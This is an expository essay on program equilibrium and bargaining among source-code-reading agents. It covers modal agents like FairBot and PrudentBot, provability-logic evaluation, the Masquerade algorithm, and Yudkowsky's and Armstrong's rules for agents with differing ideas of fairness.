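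The boxes also guarantee that every match has exactly one result, whereas simple promises to match the other player's action can be consistent with several results or none. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved the theorem behind this guarantee in 1975. If a formula A(p) contains p only inside boxes, the equation p ↔ A(p) has a solution that does not contain p, and any two solutions are provably equivalent. For example, the solution is "true" for p ↔ □p and ¬□⊥ for p ↔ ¬□p.

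The result of a match between modal agents depends only on their formulas, not on how their code is written. A modal agent also treats any two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave alike. CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, is therefore not a modal agent.

### How to decide a match

One can work out what two modal agents do without searching through proofs, by checking which statements are true in a chain of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Each world assigns "true" or "false" to every statement, and □A is true at a world exactly when A is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has no worlds below it, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. At world 1 and above, □⊥ is false, because ⊥ is false at world 0. Likewise, □□⊥ is true at worlds 0 and 1 and false from world 2 on. The axiom that PA+1 adds to PA therefore holds from world 1 on,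 and the axiom that PA+2 adds holds from world 2 on.

To decide a match, we work out the agents' formulas at world 0, then at world 1, and so on until the values stop changing. The final values are the agents' real actions. This follows from a theorem in *On GL* (Boolos, 2010) that any formula of provability logic without variables is equivalent to one built from ⊥, □⊥, □□⊥ and so on, using "and", "or" and "not". If PA is sound, all of these building blocks are false, and those in any given formula are also all false at high enough worlds. So the formula's final value in the chain of worlds is its real truth value.

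The process must stop because a match involves only finitely many boxed statements, and each can change only once, from true to false. If A is false at some world, □A is false at every higher world. The boxed statements' values at one world determine their values at the next, so if none of them changes between two consecutive worlds, none will change again.

Take PrudentBot against FairBot. Let p mean that PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, q that FairBot cooperates with PrudentBot, and r that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot. The definitions give

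- p ↔ □q and □(¬□⊥ → ¬r),
- q ↔ □p,
- r ↔ □⊥.

The expression ¬□⊥ → ¬r appears because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that the statement follows from ¬□⊥. The values are:

| Statement | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| □⊥ | true | false | false |
| r | true | false | false |
| □q | true | true | true |
| □(¬□⊥ → ¬r) | true | true | true |
| p | true | true | true |
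| q, equivalent to □p | true | true | true |

No boxed statement changes between worlds 1 and 2, so both agents cooperate.

The same method shows that the agents defect against each other if PrudentBot uses PA for both searches. PrudentBot's second condition then becomes □¬r, which is false from world 1 on because r is true at world 0. This makes p false from world 1 on, which in turn makes q false from world 2 on.

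Two members of the group, Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff, wrote a program to calculate the outcomes of such matches, and the group found PrudentBot only after it had the program. Deciding whether an arbitrary formula is a theorem of provability logic can be very hard, but according to *A primer on provability logic*, the program was fast enough to verify the examples in the 2014 paper.

### No best agent

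PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program in the table. But no program can be the best possible agent, because for any program X, somebody could write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except X. Barasz and colleagues hoped that a useful notion of the best agent might still exist among modal agents, which cannot single out a program by its text, but they found several obstacles.

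TrollBot cooperates with an opponent only if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot gets 3 against TrollBot, while PrudentBot gets 1. JustBot cooperates with an opponent exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. A program that cooperates with FairBot's exact code and defects against everything else would exploit JustBot. No modal agent can do this, because JustBot behaves like FairBot and a modal agent must treat the two alike.

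The last obstacle is a family of agents called WaitFairBot, one for each number K. Each cooperates if PA+K is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates with it. In the chain of worlds, it defects at every world from 0 to K, just as DefectBot does. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot settles on defection after some finite number of worlds. If K is large enough, the modal agent settles on defection before WaitFairBot can cooperate, and both then defect at every later world.

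PrudentBot can defect against a trustworthy partner even without a long delay. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* describes an agent that cooperates when PA proves that PA proves its opponent's cooperation. This agent is unexploitable and cooperates with itself. It defects against DefectBot, but proving this requires the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 cannot prove, so PrudentBot defects against the agent. Replacing PA+1 with a stronger theory such as PA+2 would fix this case without making PrudentBot exploitable, but WaitFairBot shows that no fixed level is enough for every opponent.

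These agents also need a perfectly reliable exchange of source code and, in their simplest form, unlimited computation. Versions with limited proof searches exist, but Barasz and colleagues warn that even these might need impractically long computations. They answer "no, not yet" to the question of whether their theorems imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. LaVictoire and colleagues add that more realistic agents might hold probabilistic beliefs about each other's algorithms instead of reading the source code, and that the results may carry over to such agents only to the extent that they still rely on deduction.

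### More than one way to cooperate

The agents' task is also easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma than it would be in most negotiations. The game has one obvious cooperative outcome, so both programmers know which proof their programs should look for. Barasz and colleagues observe that in other games, the natural counterparts of FairBot and PrudentBot only turn the original game into a coordination or bargaining game between themselves, and the theory provides no way to resolve it.

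The bargaining game with deals worth (3, 2) and (2, 3) shows the difficulty. Suppose player 1's program looks for a proof that the other program will choose the first deal, and chooses that deal if it finds one. If it finds none, it does the same for the second deal, and if that also fails, it refuses. Player 2's program is the same except that it tries the second deal first. Both programs are willing to accept either deal, so we might expect them to agree on something. The chain of worlds gives a different answer:

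| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1's program | first deal | second deal | refuse |
| Player 2's program | second deal | first deal | refuse |

At world 0 each program chooses its own player's favourite deal, at world 1 each chooses the other player's favourite, and from world 2 on both refuse, so both players get 0. If both programs try the same deal first, they agree on it by Löb's theorem, and the payoffs are (3, 2) for the first deal or (2, 3) for the second.

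## The dispute over whether proofs can choose a division, 2010–2012

Each of those two programs tries the deals in an order that its programmer chose. In 2010 Slepnev described a more general program, which looks for proofs about the outcome of each of its possible actions and takes the best action. If such a program could bargain well, nobody would have to specify which deal it should seek. Slepnev doubted that it could, and debated this at length with Benja Fallenstein, later one of LaVictoire's co-authors.

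### Maximising utility by proof

In *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, Slepnev modelled the world as a program that takes no input and computes a single number, the agent's utility. This program calls another program, the agent, which can read the code of both and outputs an action. The agent searches all proofs up to some maximum length for theorems of the form "if the agent outputs a, the utility is u", then outputs the action from the theorem with the largest u.

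Slepnev's example was Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only a closed box, or both the closed box and a second box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to take only that box. Slepnev's world program calls the agent once to decide whether to fill the closed box and again to choose which boxes to take. The agent can easily prove that taking only the closed box yields $1 million and that taking both yields $1,000, so it takes only the closed box.

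The agent reasons about actions it will not take, which is puzzling because in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Since the agent takes one box, "if the agent takes both boxes, the utility is $5 billion" is true. But the agent cannot find a proof of it. If it did, $5 billion would be the largest value on its list, so it would take both boxes and get $1,000, and PA would have proved something false. The agent cannot go through this reasoning itself, because the reasoning relies on PA's consistency. The argument rules out only values that are too high. Fallenstein pointed out that the agent might prove a meaningless low value for an action it rejects, but did not expect this to cause bad choices.

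The problem is harder when there is another agent. If two copies of the program play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each can prove that both will choose the same action. Cooperating therefore yields 3 and defecting yields 1, so they cooperate. Slepnev thought that even a slight asymmetry in the payoffs would break this argument, because the two agents would be maximising different things.

Fallenstein tried to rescue it with Löb's theorem. Suppose there is a proof that the two agents' actions match. Then each agent can prove that it gets more by cooperating than by defecting, so both cooperate, and their actions do match. Slepnev pointed out that proving an agent will cooperate also requires proving that it won't find a theorem that it would get even more by defecting, such as "if I defect, I get 42". That again requires the consistency of PA, which PA cannot prove.

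Nesov suggested a program that cooperates once it has proved that cooperating pays more than defecting. Fallenstein thought this would work if the program defected whenever it found no such proof. The Löbian argument then needs only to show that a proof exists, without relying on the absence of any proof. Slepnev objected that the program was not maximising utility, because its author had chosen to make it look for a proof favouring cooperation. Fallenstein answered that it would still defect against every opponent where defecting provably paid more, and Slepnev conceded that he had missed this. But the approach works only when there are two actions. With more, they agreed, the obvious extension would need someone to pick the favoured outcome in advance.

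### The ten-dollar game

Fallenstein wanted an agent with two properties, a narrower goal than solving all bargaining. In a symmetric game, two such agents should reach the best outcome in which both act alike. Against an opponent that always does the same thing, the agent should get as much as it can. Slepnev used a small game to show that no program with both properties can be in equilibrium with itself.

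Two programs read each other's code, and each outputs a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars their program output. Otherwise both get nothing. Against itself, Fallenstein's agent outputs 5, since outputting the same larger number would leave both players with nothing. If the program "return 9" replaces one of the two, the remaining agent can prove that outputting 1 earns $1 and any other number earns nothing. It outputs 1, and the player who submitted "return 9" gets $9 instead of $5.

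In the bargaining game, a maximiser playing for player 2 also gives in to a program that always outputs p = 1. Programs that compare source code avoid this weakness because they reject any program they don't recognise.

Fallenstein accepted that this would be a serious fault in a tournament where people submit programs. But if the world program describes the whole universe, taking $1 from a "return 9" program might be correct. Fallenstein imagined that Clippy, a fictional AI that wants only paperclips, might leave such programs lying around, and distinguished two cases:

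- If Clippy left the program there because it had worked out how the agent would respond, then the agent's response affects whether the program is there at all. An agent that reasons about the whole world should not conclude that taking $1 is best.
- If Clippy did not reason about the agent, the program would be there anyway. Naming 5 would gain nothing and lose $1.

Fallenstein could not formalise this and was unsure about the second case in particular. Some numbers help to test it. Suppose that an opponent who can predict the agent demands 9 if the agent will give in and 5 if it won't, while other opponents demand 9 regardless. The agent's winnings are then:

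| | Opponent predicts the agent | Opponent demands 9 regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Agent gives in and names 1 | $1 | $1 |
| Agent always names 5 | $5 | $0 |

If a fraction r of opponents are predictors, always naming 5 earns $5r on average and giving in earns $1, so standing firm is better when r is above one fifth. An agent that could tell predictors from other opponents would do better still, but the text "return 9" is the same from either. The cases differ in how the program came to be there, which a program game leaves out. In a richer world the agent might find this out, but an opponent who had reasoned about the agent would then want to hide having done so. Fallenstein's distinction therefore explains why giving in can be sensible, but it doesn't remove the incentive to demand 9. Under a 2013 rule, the agent deals with this incentive by refusing some unfair offers.

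### Fairness and enforcement

Slepnev also had a more general reason to doubt that maximisation could settle bargaining. Suppose someone wrote a program that maximised its own utility well in every game, including games against itself. Anyone who wanted to know the fair outcome of a game could have two copies play it and look at the result. The program would thus define a canonical solution to every bargaining problem. The literature made him think that such a solution was extremely unlikely to exist, at least when players cannot transfer payoffs, so he thought the program was equally unlikely. (He still believed at the time that Freaky Fairness had solved the transferable case.)

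This argument falls just short of a proof, because two copies of a program might reach a deal in every game through some accident of their code, such as the order in which they check proofs. Nobody would have a reason to call the deal fair, and an equally capable program that checked proofs in a different order might reach another. This possibility weakens the claim that a universal maximiser cannot exist, but it supports Slepnev's larger point, because something other than maximisation would still determine the deal.

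When Fallenstein proposed extending the two-action program, Slepnev replied that people kept moving old ideas from one enforcement method (matching source code) to another (Löbian cooperation) and hoping that fairness would result. "Fairness and enforcement are orthogonal issues," he wrote. In his view, a programmer needed a separate method for finding a fair outcome, and any accepted one would work. The program could then use Löb's theorem to reach that outcome, and fall back on a safe action if that failed.

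He didn't think better mathematics would necessarily supply the missing part. Some games may have no determinate answer because their descriptions leave out facts that decide the outcome in practice. In Ariel Rubinstein's bargaining model, for example, the division depends on how heavily each player discounts the future, so the game looks indeterminate if its description omits this.

Slepnev later returned to the discussion with Nash's 1953 paper *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, which seemed to give a unique fair solution for two players. He had tried and failed to recast that solution as a kind of utility maximisation. A reader called Perplexed suggested treating the pair as a new agent whose utility is the sum of the logarithms of the two players' gains. Maximising that sum is the same as maximising the product of the gains, so in the bargaining game the new agent would choose (2.5, 2.5).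 This turns Nash's solution into maximisation, but someone must first decide what the pair should maximise.

### Masquerade

LaVictoire, writing as orthonormal, made a further attempt in 2012. He wanted a single algorithm that would defect against CooperateBot and DefectBot and cooperate with FairBot and with itself, without any special code for recognising them. He called it Masquerade, because it tries on simpler agents as masks. Given an opponent, it does the following:

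1. For each mask, look for a proof of how the mask and the opponent would act against each other.
2. Pick the mask that gets the highest payoff.
3. If that payoff is better than mutual defection, look for a proof that the opponent will treat Masquerade as it treats the mask. If there is one, make the mask's move.
4. In all other cases, defect.

Without step 3, an opponent could cooperate with the FairBot mask and defect against Masquerade itself.

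LaVictoire's first proof that this worked had a fatal flaw. For Masquerade and FairBot to cooperate, FairBot must prove that Masquerade will choose a cooperative mask. This requires proving that no other mask could defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates. No mask can do this, but FairBot cannot prove that without assuming that its own proof system is consistent.

One troublesome mask was AntiFairBot, which defects if it can prove that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. When AntiFairBot plays FairBot, neither finds the proof it is looking for, so AntiFairBot cooperates and FairBot defects. But proving this takes a stronger theory than the one the two agents use. Dropping such masks was not enough, because Masquerade needs at least FairBot and DefectBot, and FairBot could not even prove that it defects against DefectBot.

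In the repaired version, those two are the only masks for the Prisoner's Dilemma, and FairBot now searches PA, then PA+1, and so on up to a fixed level. At each level it looks first for a proof that its opponent cooperates, then for a proof that its opponent defects. It stops at the first proof it finds and makes the same move as its opponent. Other agents can therefore work out what FairBot does without waiting for its whole search to fail. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PA+3 proves that it cooperates with Masquerade, and PA+4 proves that two Masquerades cooperate.

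Against another Masquerade, the DefectBot mask gets 1 and the FairBot mask gets 3. Each program therefore picks FairBot and looks for a proof that the other cooperates. Such proofs exist by Löb's theorem, so both cooperate. Against CooperateBot, the DefectBot mask gets 4 and the FairBot mask only 3, so Masquerade defects.

Wei Dai questioned a step in the match with FairBot. PA+3 had to prove that no weaker theory had already proved that Masquerade defects, and this seemed to require PA+3 to prove its own consistency. Fallenstein supplied the missing step in the discussion of orthonormal's proof. Suppose that PA+3 proves that Masquerade cooperates, but a weaker theory has already proved that it defects. PA+3 would then prove both and be inconsistent. But if Masquerade defects, PA+3 has no proof that FairBot cooperates, and a theory that fails to prove something must be consistent. The supposition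 therefore leads to a contradiction, and this argument can be formalized in PA+3.

LaVictoire hoped to extend the algorithm to other games by having each mask offer a deal, an outcome that both players prefer to some Nash equilibrium. If the opponent rejected the offer, the mask would play its part in that equilibrium. In the bargaining game, each mask would offer some value of p and refuse if it found no proof of agreement.

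LaVictoire had already noticed that if each program insists on the best deal its opponent would accept from a mask, two programs with different favourites fail to agree, even if each would have accepted a compromise from a simpler agent. He now planned to have Masquerade try several good deals in turn, using stronger theories as it went. The programs would then need to try deals in compatible orders.

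LaVictoire also looked for a way to judge such agents by regret. A programmer regrets a program's choice against some opponent if adding an instruction for that opponent alone would have earned more. He excused regrets that stronger proof searches could have prevented, and asked for an agent that would leave its programmer with no others. FairBot fails because it cooperates with CooperateBot, when defecting would earn more. Masquerade fails because it cooperates with a program he called StupidBot, although it could safely defect. StupidBot cooperates with any program that PA+4 proves will cooperate with FairBot.

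LaVictoire thought some agent might meet the standard in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but he expected that none would in bargaining games, because there was "too much room for one-upsmanship". The ten-dollar game shows why this is plausible. When two maximisers split the money equally, either programmer could regret not adding "against this opponent, return 9", since the other program would have settled for $1. If both add it, both get nothing.

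### A deal that depends on ignorance

Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012) describes a different obstacle. In this case, finding more proofs prevents a deal, whereas in the cases so far it has helped programs make one.

Imagine that you are an AI that wants only paperclips. Omega, an imaginary being whose word you can trust, reports that it has calculated the millionth digit of pi and found it odd. It has therefore put you in control of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. Had the digit been even, it would have put a staple maximiser in control of a universe that could produce 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. You check the calculation, and the digit is odd. The staple maximiser then asks you to hand over control, on the grounds that you would both have agreed to swap before you knew the digit. The number of paperclips in each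 case is:

| | Each keeps control | They swap |
|---|---|---|
| Digit is odd | 10¹⁰ | 0 |
| Digit is even | 0 | 10²⁰ |

If you give each row a probability of one half, swapping yields ten billion times as many paperclips on average. Once you know that the digit is odd, you lose everything by swapping. Both agents can gain from a deal only while they don't know the digit. Afterwards, the loser has nothing to offer the winner, which already has its favourite outcome.

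Wei Dai asked how much knowledge an agent should disregard if the staple maximiser is right. Should it honour the deal it would have made without knowing the first digit of pi, or without knowing that 1 + 1 = 2? If the staple maximiser is wrong, should the two agents have refused the deal even before they knew? Wei Dai also gave a practical version, in which two people build an AI together. They could fix the weights on their goals now, while they know little about what the AI will be able to achieve, or have the AI apply a bargaining solution later, when it knows more.

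One participant argued that the agent should keep control, because both agents know the digit and should coordinate using that knowledge, and because the universe with the even digit could not have existed and so does not matter. Another asked what the agent should do if Omega explained the situation and let it rewrite itself before it could calculate the digit. Rewriting itself to hand over control would then seem right, and a good decision theory should not need rewriting. The first participant changed position more than once, troubled that learning the digit made the agent worse off in expectation whatever the digit was. Both ended up unsure of the answer.

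Another argument for handing over control used a bet. Suppose an AI must write a successor that will face a bet on the digit. If the digit is even, the successor wins $10,000, but only if it is the kind of program that would pay $100 if the digit were odd. An AI that thinks odd and even equally likely should write a successor that pays, because the bet is worth $4,950 on average. The successor should pay even after it has calculated that the digit is odd. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a follow-up from March 2012, also favours an algorithm that pays when shown a proof that it has lost. The participant who proposed the bet acknowledged that it might show only that probabilities are a strange way to represent uncertainty about mathematics.

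Others questioned the set-up. The deal makes sense only if the staple maximiser would have handed over control in the opposite case. How Omega chose the digit may also matter. If it picked a position in pi at random, swapping looks like a fair gamble, but if it searched for an odd digit, there may never have been a chance of an even one. Some doubted that the opposite case was well defined, since it requires an agent to check the digit correctly and find that it is even.

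One proposal was for the agent to decide as if it knew only what its programmers knew when they built it. They knew the first digit of pi but not the millionth, so the agent would honour deals that depended on the millionth digit but not on the first. This gives Wei Dai's question a definite answer, though two agents built at different times might disagree about which deals to honour.

In September 2013, participants at a MIRI workshop worked on a variant of the problem. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* describes a series of attempts, many by its author and Paul Christiano, that ended with an idea that seemed to work. But Wei Dai was still confused about bets of this kind when he commented on *VDT*, a humorous 2025 post about decision theory.

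## A rule for agents that disagree about fairness, 2013

Two programs that insist on different deals end up with nothing, however well they can enforce a deal. At a workshop in 2013, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky thought of a way for such programs to keep some of the gains. He described it in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* and asked whether anyone had seen the idea before.

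### The slanted offer

Yudkowsky's example is a four-round Prisoner's Dilemma with slightly different payoffs from those used so far. In each round, both players get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. The players know each other's source code, so they can use Löbian cooperation to make a deal binding. Over the four rounds, each player gets 8 if both always defect and 12 if both always cooperate.

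Suppose your opponent will agree only to a deal in which you cooperate in all four rounds and it cooperates in three. You would get 3 × 3 + 0 = 9, and your opponent would get 3 × 3 + 5 = 14. If you refuse, it will defect in every round and you will both get 8. You would get 1 more by accepting, but Yudkowsky thought it obvious that a rational agent should refuse. If your code shows that you would accept (9, 14), nobody who reads it has a reason to offer you (12, 12). An opponent who can see that you would refuse gets 8 by insisting on (9, 14) and 12 by offering (12, 12) instead.

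The people at the workshop wrote a definition of unexploitability on a whiteboard. It assumes a fair outcome N, which they called "magical" because they weren't trying to say how to find it. A rational agent should do worse than N only if its opponent also does worse than N. If bargaining fails, the same condition applies with the Nash equilibrium in place of N. This second condition rules out giving in to blackmail, since a victim who gives in does worse than the Nash equilibrium while the blackmailer does better.

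This definition covers many more games than the definition Barasz and colleagues used for the Prisoner's Dilemma, but whether an agent is exploitable depends on the fairness point. An agent that accepts (11, 13) is exploitable if the fairness point is (12, 12), but not if it is (11, 13).

### When to accept less

An agent could satisfy the definition by demanding N and falling back on the Nash equilibrium whenever its opponent refused. Yudkowsky noticed that the definition also allows deals between these two outcomes. Suppose your opponent honestly believes that (12, 12) favours you and that (11, 13) is fair. If you accept (11, 13), your opponent gets 13 instead of 12 because of its view of fairness, which gives other agents a reason to adopt the same view.

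If you accept (10, 11) instead, your opponent gets 11, which is less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing with you, so you have given nobody a reason to skew their idea of fairness. You both still get more than 8. Your opponent can accept on the same grounds, because your 10 is less than the 11 it thinks you deserve.

(In fact (11, 13) is slightly out of reach in this game. The payoffs add up to 24 only if both players cooperate in every round, and if you average 11, your opponent can average at most about 12.67. The argument works equally well with that figure.)

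The rule is to accept less than your fair share only if the other side also gets less than its share under your fairness point. Each further step away from that point must reduce the opponent's gain, even if it reduces yours more. The penalty must also account for the opponent's other opportunities. Offering a buyer half as many paperclips at an unfairly low price doesn't penalize the buyer if they can get the other half next door on the same terms.

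### Armstrong's version

The researcher Stuart Armstrong replied with a formula. Each player names the point on the Pareto frontier that it considers fair and receives the payoff that the other player's point assigns to it. If player 1 names (a₁, a₂) and player 2 names (b₁, b₂), the outcome is (b₁, a₂). For the fairness points (12, 12) and (11, 13), the formula gives (11, 12), which is better for both players than (10, 11).

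In the bargaining game, suppose player 1 considers (3, 2) fair and player 2 considers (2, 3) fair. Player 1's acceptable set contains every feasible outcome that gives player 2 at most 2, and player 2's contains every feasible outcome that gives player 1 at most 2. The best outcome in both sets is (2, 2). The players can reach it with a lottery that gives each deal a 40% chance and no deal a 20% chance. On average, each gets 0.5 less than from a fair coin flip between the deals, but 2 more than if both held out.

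A player's claim doesn't affect its own payoff, so the player neither gains nor loses by exaggerating. If player 1 moderates its claim to (2.5, 2.5), the outcome becomes (2, 2.5), and player 1 still gets 2.

The payoff of 2 is also the lowest that either player gets anywhere on the frontier. In *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton connect the 2013 proposal with a later guarantee that each player gets at least this much. They point out that Yudkowsky's procedure secures this minimum if everyone takes part, but that he did not prove that each player would choose to.

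### Adding a slope

Yudkowsky replied that Armstrong's formula was not what he had in mind. He wanted each agent to list outcomes that start at its fairness point and get steadily worse for both sides, such as (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The list would stop well short of the Nash equilibrium, which the agent would keep as a last resort. Two agents with such lists should be able to meet somewhere in the middle unless one has a very skewed idea of fairness, and each would do worse by claiming more.

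In Yudkowsky's list, the opponent loses 1 for every 2 that the agent loses. *Cooperative Oracles*, a formal treatment from 2017 that defines fair sets through fixed points, has an example with a gentler slope. For every unit by which an agent falls short of its own fair share, it lowers the most it will let the other have by 0.1. With the same slope in the bargaining game, the acceptable sets become

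- u₂ ≤ 2 − 0.1(3 − u₁) for player 1, and
- u₁ ≤ 2 − 0.1(3 − u₂) for player 2.

The best outcome in both sets is the point where both limits hold exactly. The two conditions are symmetric, so both players get the same amount u, where u = 2 − 0.1(3 − u) = 1.7 + 0.1u. Solving for u gives about 1.89.

Now suppose player 1 moderates its claim to (2.5, 2.5) while player 2 stays at (2, 3). Player 1's limit becomes u₂ ≤ 2.5 − 0.1(2.5 − u₁) = 2.25 + 0.1u₁, and player 2's is still u₁ ≤ 1.7 + 0.1u₂. Substituting the first into the second gives u₁ = 1.925 + 0.01u₁, so u₁ is about 1.94 and u₂ is about 2.44. By moderating its claim, player 1 has raised its own payoff as well as player 2's.

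| Player 1's fairness point | Outcome without a slope | Outcome with a slope of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | (2, 2) | (1.89, 1.89) |
| (2.5, 2.5) | (2, 2.5) | (1.94, 2.44) |
| (2, 3) | (2, 3) | (2, 3) |

If player 1 claims x and leaves 5 − x for player 2, the same calculation gives player 1 a payoff of (20 − x)/9, so each extra unit it claims lowers its payoff by a ninth of a unit.

A slope has the technical disadvantage that its value depends on the scales of the two players' utilities, because it is an exchange rate between them. If we multiply player 2's utilities by 1.2, player 1's slope has to change from 0.1 to 0.12 to describe the same acceptable set. Armstrong's formula uses only the two fairness points and needs no such adjustment.

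### Whether the slope is worth having

Armstrong defended his version as the best the players can do if neither may get more than the other thinks fair. One reader at first agreed that it was better for both, but then decided it had a flaw. A player's claim doesn't affect its own payoff, so it can use the claim to hurt the other player without losing anything. The reader imagined "pirates", agents that maximise their own payoff but break ties by choosing whatever is worst for the other side. Under Armstrong's version, a pirate playing as player 1 would always claim (3, 2) and leave player 2 with 2. Any slope, however small, gives the pirate a reason not to do this.

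An agent that values the other's loss is harder to deter. With player 2's slope at 0.1, player 1 loses a tenth of a unit for every unit its claim takes from player 2. This deters player 1 if it values each unit of player 2's loss at less than a tenth of a unit of its own gain. Otherwise, player 2 needs a steeper slope.

Another participant worried that a player free to choose its fairness point could blackmail the other by threatening to choose a harsher one unless the other made concessions. The reply was that every system is open to this, since even if a coin toss chose one player to dictate the outcome, each could promise beforehand to be a kinder dictator if the other promised the same, or threaten to be a crueller one.

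The slope can itself look like a threat, since it makes the other player worse off in order to change its behaviour. The reader who had imagined the pirates called it "pure blackmail" but was willing to make an exception, because complying costs nothing and making the threat costs next to nothing. The bargaining game bears this out. If the fairness points stay at (3, 2) and (2, 3) and each player either uses a slope of 0.1 or doesn't, the payoffs are:

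| | Player 2 has no slope | Player 2 has a slope |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 has no slope | 2, 2 | 1.9, 2 |
| Player 1 has a slope | 2, 1.9 | 1.89, 1.89 |

By adding a slope, player 1 lowers player 2's payoff by about 0.1 and its own by at most about 0.01. Player 2 can avoid the whole penalty by accepting player 1's fairness point, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2, the same as when neither player has a slope.

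The table also shows why slopes might disappear. Once the claims are fixed, a player never gains by having a slope and sometimes loses a little. One reader worked out that two agents choosing their slopes on this basis would make them as flat as possible and end up very close to Armstrong's outcome. The reader with the pirates agreed that this would happen between sufficiently intelligent agents who could read each other's decision algorithms perfectly, and called the penalty "training wheels". Another participant thought that agents known to ignore blackmail should use no penalty at all.

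Yudkowsky had a different reason for wanting a slope. An agent may meet many opponents, a few of whom may be exploitable. Suppose that most opponents consider (2.5, 2.5) fair but a fraction r would accept (3, 2), and that player 1 gets whatever it claims if its opponent allows it that much. Without slopes, player 1 gets 2.5 from the ordinary opponents whether it claims 2.5 or 3, but it gets 3 from the exploitable ones by claiming 3. Claiming 3 is therefore better if even one agent in the population is exploitable. If players on both sides reason this way, they often make incompatible claims and get (2, 2) when they could have had (2.5, 2.5).

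With slopes of 0.1, claiming 3 gets player 1 only about 2.44 from an ordinary opponent, a loss of 0.056, but gains it 0.5 from an exploitable one. If r is the fraction of opponents that are exploitable, the skewed claim is worthwhile only if 0.5r is greater than 0.056(1 − r), so more than 10% of opponents must be exploitable. In this example, the critical fraction always equals the slope, so a slope of 0.2 would deter the skewed claim until exploitable agents made up 20% of the population.

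I find no similar justification for a slope between two agents who meet once and already know each other's claims.

### Where the fairness point comes from

With the slope in place, player 1's best claim against an opponent that insists on (2, 3) is also (2, 3). If player 1 adjusted its fairness point to each opponent, player 2 could therefore get 3 just by insisting on it. A participant in the discussion objected that agents who revise their idea of fairness to fit other agents' are trivially exploitable. Another replied that this depends on how they revise it, since an agent might do so only when it benefited. Yudkowsky warns against choosing the series of fallback outcomes separately for each opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims.

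The fairness point has to come from outside the rule. If both players consider (3, 2) fair, they get (3, 2), and neither gains by changing its claim alone. The same is true of every other point on the frontier. When a reader objected that there is no standard way to compare two agents' utilities, Yudkowsky answered that he was asking only how to implement a fair solution if one were available. He hoped that the properties of a good implementation might later help identify the solution.

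He also expected agents to look for a "Galactic Schelling Point", an answer that agents would settle on independently because each expected the others to choose it. One reader proposed Nash's solution. Others doubted that agents would agree so easily, and one pointed to experiments in which people from different cultures had different ideas about how to divide a sum of money.

Economists had already studied this kind of disagreement as meta-bargaining. Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza (2012), in *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems*, trace it to a 1986 model by Eric van Damme, in which each player supports a general bargaining solution, such as Nash's, and a mechanism turns the two solutions into one outcome. According to *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory*, only one solution is an equilibrium choice under van Damme's mechanism, whereas any shared fairness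 point is an equilibrium under Yudkowsky's rule. But van Damme's players must support a solution and accept a common mechanism, while Yudkowsky's agents need only decide which outcomes they will accept. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) showed that van Damme's mechanism can also waste value and proposed a modified version.

### Recovering the lost value

At (2, 2), the players together get 1 less than they could. One reader suggested giving the difference to a third agent. If payoffs are transferable, the two players still get 2 each and the third agent gets 1, so nothing is wasted and neither player gains by exaggerating. However, the third agent might bribe one of them to make an extreme claim. The reader thought that slightly lower payoffs for the two players could offset bribes that were hard to hide, and that a larger group could make bribery impractical. The idea fails if everyone must take part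 in the deal, because then no outsider is left to receive the difference.

The players could also keep bargaining. Anbarci and Yi (1992), in *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, analysed a procedure for players who propose different solutions. Each stage improves the disagreement point, and in the limit the players reach the Pareto frontier.

A simple procedure of this kind can reward the greedier player. Suppose the players treat (2, 2) as the new disagreement point and each asks for 80% of the remaining unit. Each gets the 20% that the other leaves, which brings them to (2.2, 2.2), and they repeat the process with the remaining 0.6. Their payoffs approach (2.5, 2.5). But if player 1 asks for 90% every time, it still gets 20% of what remains at each stage, while player 2 gets only 10%, and the payoffs approach (2.67, 2.33). Armstrong had noticed a similar danger in his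 own version, where negotiating further improvements would give the players a new opportunity for blackmail.

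## Bargaining agents built in provability logic, 2015

Yudkowsky's rule determines which outcomes an agent should accept. Two programs that follow it must still find the same outcome, and each needs a proof that the other will act to bring it about. In 2015 LaVictoire showed how modal agents could do this, using a suggestion from Fallenstein for the hardest step.

### The conditional offer

LaVictoire started from instructions of the form "if I can prove that you will choose X, I choose Y; otherwise I choose Z." X and Y are the two players' parts in a deal, and Z is what the program does without one. FairBot is the simplest example, with "cooperate" for X and Y and "defect" for Z.

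If both players can see the same random numbers, X and Y can be more complicated. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that FairBot played earlier, each player gets 3 if both cooperate, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. Suppose the deal is that both players cooperate if a shared coin lands heads, and only player 1 defects if it lands tails. On average, player 1 gets 3.5 and player 2 gets 1.5. If each program plays its part whenever it can prove that the other will, and defects otherwise, Löb's theorem guarantees that both find their proofs.

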